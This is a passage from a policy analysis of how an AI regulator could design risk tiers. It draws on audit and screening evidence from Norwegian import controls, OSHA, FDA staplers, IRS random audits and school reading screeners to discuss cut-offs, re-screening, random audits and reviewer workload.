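| Register every system | Systems that nobody screens | Norwegian importers | Partial: EU providers that claim an exemption must register |
| Set the cut-off by the cost of errors | Misses near the cut-off | Medical devices, in a simple form | Anthropic and OpenAI moved unclear cases up in 2025 |
| Let any test raise the tier | Misses by a single test | Reading tests | The EU can designate models below its compute threshold |
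| Send clear cases straight to the top | Delay and losses at later gates | First-grade reading trial | Partial: the EU's profiling rule, from 2027 |
| Re-screen | Errors that appear after the first test | Reading, workplace safety | Developers retest some updated models |
| Audit a random sample of the low tier | Misses that nobody has noticed | Tax, workplace safety | Researchers have proposed random audits inside AI companies |
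| Keep basic duties in every tier | Harm after a miss | Surgical staplers | Mostly voluntary in the EU |

### Registering every system

A full register lets an authority see the systems in its low tier. Each developer gives its system's name and purpose and a contact, even if it thinks the system belongs in the lowest tier. This takes little effort, and the authority needs the list before it can pick systems at random for an audit.

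Norway's environment agency made such a list from customs records, without waiting for firms to come forward. In 2007 it began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics, but it knew little about which importers obeyed them. It identified 1,975 firms, then chose firms at random and carried out 534 audits by the end of 2010 (Telle, 2012, *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*).

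The list missed smugglers, who don't appear in customs records, and included some firms that had closed or stopped importing. An AI authority would have a harder job because software can cross a border without leaving a customs record.

Under *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, inspects a random sample of the workplaces that failed to send in their required injury figures. An employer therefore can't be sure of avoiding inspection by not reporting, as long as OSHA knows that the workplace exists.

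### Setting the cut-off by the cost of each mistake

A regulator who is unsure about a system can choose the tier with the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that the system is high-risk, C_under the cost of a miss and C_over the cost of a false alarm. The low tier has an expected cost of p × C_under, and the high tier has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over. The high tier is therefore cheaper when

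p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. A system with a 15% chance of being high-risk then goes into the high tier, although it probably isn't high-risk.

The same costs can determine which of the two cut-offs is better in the running example of 1,000 systems. The table shows the total cost of each, with one false alarm counted as one unit.

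| Cost of one miss | Original cut-off (30 misses, 85 false alarms) | Lower cut-off (15 misses, 170 false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 215 |
| 9 | 355 | 305 |
| 30 | 985 | 620 |

The lower cut-off is worthwhile when a miss is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm (85 ÷ 15). The harm counted for a miss should include only what the high tier would have prevented.

American law handles uncertainty about medical devices more simply, by putting new ones in class III, the strictest of three classes. According to FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021), any device that was not on the market before May 1976 stays in that class until the FDA, which regulates devices, moves it down or finds it substantially equivalent to a device that doesn't need the strictest form of approval. The agency doesn't have to prove that a new device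 is dangerous. But a new device that matches a wrongly classified older one can enter the same low class.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also applied stronger safeguards to models when tests could not rule out danger. The classification tool in the German start-up study instead settled tied votes in favour of the lower tier. Changing that rule would have little downside beyond some extra false alarms.

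The cost rule is hard to apply because nobody has agreed on the numbers. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find that no major AI framework states an acceptable level of risk as a figure. They propose that authorities publish one before anyone tests a system, as aviation regulators do. Those regulators limit the failure probability of a safety-critical function, such as flight control, to one in a billion per operating hour. A published figure would at least keep each company from choosing one that suited its own product.

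The rule is also hard to apply to catastrophic harm. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 0.01%. A developer is unlikely to have a test that can distinguish a 0.01% chance of disaster from a 0.1% chance.

### Making it easier to move up than down

As with reading tests, letting any one of several tests raise a system's tier reduces misses but adds false alarms. If five independent tests each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless systems, together they would flag about 23% of them.

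Moving a system to a lower risk tier should require more evidence than moving it to a higher one. Suppose the authority reviews the 205 systems in its high tier to decide which can move down. Each review wrongly clears 10% of the dangerous systems and correctly clears 80% of the harmless ones. Errors in successive reviews are independent.

| Rule for moving down | Dangerous systems released (of 120) | Harmless systems released (of 85) |
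|---|---|---|
| One clean review | 12 | 68 |
| Two clean reviews | About 1 | About 54 |

The second review keeps about 11 additional dangerous systems in the high tier, but it also keeps about 14 harmless ones there. The researchers in the first-grade reading trial used a similar rule that required a child to do well for two periods before moving down.

American device law, by contrast, sets the same requirements for moving an existing type of device to a higher or lower risk tier. The FDA must publish a proposal, hold a meeting of an expert panel, consider public comments and rely on publicly available scientific evidence. The agency proposed stricter rules for surgical staplers in April 2019, and the panel unanimously supported them about five weeks later, but the order did not take effect until October 2021.

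An authority could instead raise the tier at once and hear objections afterwards. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes something similar inside AI companies, though no company has tested it. Auditors would ask staff to explain research that AI had helped to produce. If nobody could explain it adequately, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it, and the pause would stay in force during an appeal. If staff failed to meet the auditors in time, the same pause would apply until they did.

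These rules could give developers that choose their own tests a reason to run fewer, if every extra test can raise a model's tier and none can easily lower it. The authority would therefore have to decide which tests are compulsory.

### Sending the clearest cases straight to the top

When a system is plainly dangerous, further screening mainly adds delay, and it can wrongly release a system that the first screen caught. If the first screen catches 120 dangerous systems and a second screen has a sensitivity of 90%, the second will wrongly release 12 of them. If the 60 clearest cases skip the second screen, it will release only six.

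The best evidence comes from the first-grade reading trial, in which the weakest readers gained about two months of progress by starting immediately in the top tier. No comparable trial exists for AI systems, but the EU's profiling rule works similarly by overriding exemptions that would otherwise put a system in a lower tier.

OSHA also sends inspectors first to workplaces with high reported injury rates. The 652 inspections under its targeting programme between April 2023 and December 2024 found more violations per visit than the agency's other planned inspections outside construction, but about as many serious ones, so the higher total may overstate the gain in safety. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a commentary on research into OSHA's choices, suggests that regulators look for a simple, explainable rule that gets most of the benefit of machine learning.

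A rule based on reported injuries also moves employers that record every injury to the front of the queue, ahead of employers that look safe because they hide theirs. An AI authority that relied on companies' own incident reports would have the same problem and would need another way to check companies that report nothing.

### Screening again on a schedule and after changes

Re-screening on a schedule works even if nobody reports a change, but re-screening after specified events allows a faster response. For an AI system, these events could include a new use, a new tool such as web access, a major update or an incident.

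OSHA can inspect a workplace because its injury rate is rising, even if the latest rate alone would not prompt an inspection. One of OSHA's inspection lists contains workplaces whose rate was at least twice the national average in 2022 and rose each year from 2021 to 2023.

Based on an analysis of 480 incidents, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) proposes outside audits of AI systems every quarter for the top tier, every six months for the middle tier, and every year for the lowest. The paper projects that compliance with the EU's AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85%. That projection rests on 24 incidents in which companies were already monitoring their own systems, and the paper acknowledges selection bias. Such companies may be more careful in other ways too.

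Frequent checks of the low tier would take a lot of work. In the running example, yearly re-screening would mean 795 checks a year, almost four times the number of systems in the high tier. Checking every three years would reduce that to 265 a year. The authority could keep most checks short by asking only what has changed, then repeating the full screen if a change could affect the system's tier.

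The screen also needs updating. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that some risk scores in a programme the tax authority uses to choose audits had not changed since 2001. If the screen is out of date, retesting a system may only repeat the original mistake.

Even a good second review achieves little if nobody acts on its findings. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, supervisors began to identify problems with Silicon Valley Bank's governance and risk management in 2018 but still rated its management satisfactory from that year through 2020. An AI authority could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which findings will automatically raise a system's tier.

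### Auditing a random sample of the low tier

An audit of the low tier can find a misplaced system whatever the reason for the mistake, provided the system is on the list. It also lets the authority estimate the screen's sensitivity. The table shows the chance that an audit finds at least one misplaced system, assuming that the low tier is large and that auditors recognise every misplaced system they examine.

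| Share of the low tier in the wrong place | 20 audits | 50 audits | 100 audits | 300 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 54% | 85% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 26% |

The first row matches the running example, in which 30 of the 795 low-tier systems are dangerous. In the 1% row, where 1% of systems are misplaced, 300 audits would find at least one misplaced system 95% of the time. An authority that finds none in 300 can therefore be about 95% confident that the true share is below 1%.

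It is much easier to find one misplaced system than to estimate how many there are. If audits of 100 of the 795 systems found four misplaced, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be roughly 1.1% to 9.9%, or about 9 to 79 systems. The screen caught 120 dangerous systems, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 60% to 93%.

Auditors also have to be able to recognise misplaced systems. New York City's reviewers caught about one in 17 of the potential problems that state auditors found. If auditors in the running example recognised misplaced systems at that rate, 100 audits would have only about a 20% chance of finding at least one. A clean result from weak auditors could do harm by making the low tier look safe.

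OSHA already inspects a random sample of workplaces that reported low injury rates, to check whether their figures are accurate. Its total of 652 inspections covers all its lists, so that number doesn't show how often workplaces that reported low rates were dangerous.

*Under-recording of work-related injuries and illnesses* (Fagan and Hodgson, 2017) reports that OSHA inspectors found record-keeping violations in close to half of the facilities they visited from 2009 to 2012. It concludes that employers with lower reported injury rates were more likely to have left injuries out. OSHA targeted low rates in historically dangerous industries, and the campaign group PEER reports that the agency paused the programme after 142 inspections to change how it chose workplaces. Because the sample was not random, the result shows that a low reported risk can be misleading, but not how often this happens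 across the economy.

Random audits burden many people who have done nothing wrong. The IRS, the US tax authority, has audited about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to improve how it selects suspicious returns. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) calls the people selected "guinea pigs" and recommends paying those whose tax bill doesn't change, unless they committed fraud.

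Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, looked for a way to select audits that would burden fewer honest taxpayers. They used results from random audits between 2006 and 2014 to simulate an agency that could audit 600 returns a year. The mixed method in the table first selects the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, then draws the rest at random, giving riskier returns a higher chance of selection.

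| How the agency chooses returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error in the estimate for all taxpayers | Spread of that error between runs (percentage points) | Audits that changed the tax by less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 | 53% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 | 37% |
| Mixed | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5 | 38% |

An agency that audited only the most suspicious returns would find the most unpaid tax but consistently misjudge taxpayers as a whole. The mixed method found over three times as much unpaid tax as random audits, and its estimates were about right on average. But they varied more than estimates from purely random audits, so any single one could be well off. An AI authority would probably conduct far fewer than 600 audits a year, so its estimates would vary even more.

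For AI, random audits are still a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues propose choosing some audits inside AI companies at random and others because of warning signs. By their calculation, auditors would need 17 random checks for a 99% chance of catching at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. They recommend relying more on warning signs when failures are rare.

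### Keeping basic duties in every tier

A miss does less harm if the low tier still has some duties. Logs help an investigator work out what went wrong, and incident reports can alert the authority to a mistake its screen missed.

The FDA raised the risk class of surgical staplers, which surgeons use to cut and join tissue inside the body, after it received reports of accidents. Before 2021 it kept them in class I, its lowest class, alongside simple hand-held instruments. It still counted more than 41,000 adverse event reports linked to them between January 2011 and March 2018, including 366 deaths and almost 9,000 serious injuries (Mulero, 2019, *FDA Flags 41,000 Adverse Event Reports Linked to Surgical Staplers, Staples*). It then moved staplers for internal use to class II, which requires a review before sale, performance tests and clearer warnings.

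The reports helped to correct the tier, but the FDA did not propose changing the class until more than eight years after the first reports in that count. The main count also understated the problem, because many more malfunctions reached the agency through a separate system of summary reports. A large number of reports does not by itself prove that a product is unusually dangerous. Some commenters on the proposal pointed out that surgeons use staplers in a very large number of operations. An AI authority would likewise need to know how widely people use a system before it could interpret the number of incidents.

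The EU's AI Act gives regulators much less information about its lowest tier. Gasiola and colleagues note that for minimal-risk systems, the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct and voluntary compliance with the high-risk requirements. The argument against compulsory duties is that they would burden developers of harmless systems. In the running example, 795 developers would have to keep logs so that the authority could learn more about 30 dangerous systems. A duty to report serious incidents would be less of a burden, since a developer with no incidents would have almost nothing to do.

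### How over-tiering can swamp the reviewers

Several of these designs put more systems into the high tier. Suppose the lower cut-off sends 305 systems there each year, but the authority can fully review only 205. The queue grows by 100 a year, so after three years a new arrival waits about a year and a half. Until the authority reviews it, a system has the high-tier label but little of the added oversight.

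The authority could shorten its reviews instead. But in the earlier harm model, where full reviews prevent half of incidents, the lower cut-off does more harm than good if shortened reviews prevent less than about 44% (0.5 × 120 ÷ 135).

There is some evidence from software development that reviewers fall behind. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had increased while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This doesn't prove that the reviews got worse, since better tools may catch some faults automatically. But the researchers also quote staff at AI companies who say they no longer read or understand much of the code that AI writes.

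When screening flags a large number of pupils, schools add a second, more detailed test. Brendefur, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Early Elementary Mathematics Screener and Diagnostic Tool*, calculate that a test of 30 to 45 minutes would take 10 to 15 hours for a class of 20 young children, while a ten-minute test would take 3.3 hours. They cite an older study in which testing in stages cut the resources needed by up to 58%. That study concerned young people at risk of delinquency, so the saving may be quite different for AI systems.

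An AI authority could use the second test only to decide how much attention each system gets within the high tier, which would avoid dropping dangerous systems from the tier at that stage. All 305 systems would have to keep logs and report incidents, but only the riskiest would get an immediate full review.

### What a regulator with few staff can do

Norway's environment agency had enough staff for about 50 on-site audits a year among almost 2,000 firms, and charged the firms for the cost. An AI authority of that size could begin with a register, incident reports from every tier and a small random audit. Placing the clearest cases directly in the top tier would also save time. A much lower cut-off or yearly re-screening of every system would need more reviewers, unless the authority kept the extra duties and checks very light.

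Companies that audit themselves can miss or hide many violations. The Norwegian agency randomly assigned firms to either audit themselves or be visited by inspectors, who filled in the same form. The agency found violations at 54% of the firms it visited and only 30% of those that audited themselves. If the visits found every violator, self-audits had a sensitivity of about 56%. Telle notes that some firms may have misunderstood the rules instead of hiding a violation, but a dangerous product stays in use in both cases.

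An audit can also change how a firm behaves. Of the firms the agency had audited the year before, 26% had a violation, compared with 41% of the others. But a letter warning firms that audits would become more frequent had no detectable effect. Telle suggests this is because the agency usually gives violators a warning before it punishes them. A small authority therefore shouldn't count on a few audits to deter other firms from choosing the wrong tier.

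A busy office may also skip audits that look difficult. OSHA's local offices choose how many workplaces to put in each round, usually between 5 and 50, based on their staff and the area they cover. Software then picks the workplaces at random, and the office generally has to open an inspection at every one before starting another round.

A small authority can combine its audit results over several years. At 20 random audits a year, it would complete 100 in five years, enough for a reliable check in the running example if the share of misplaced systems stayed the same. That is a long time to wait when overseeing AI, and by then many of the systems audited first will have changed or gone out of use.
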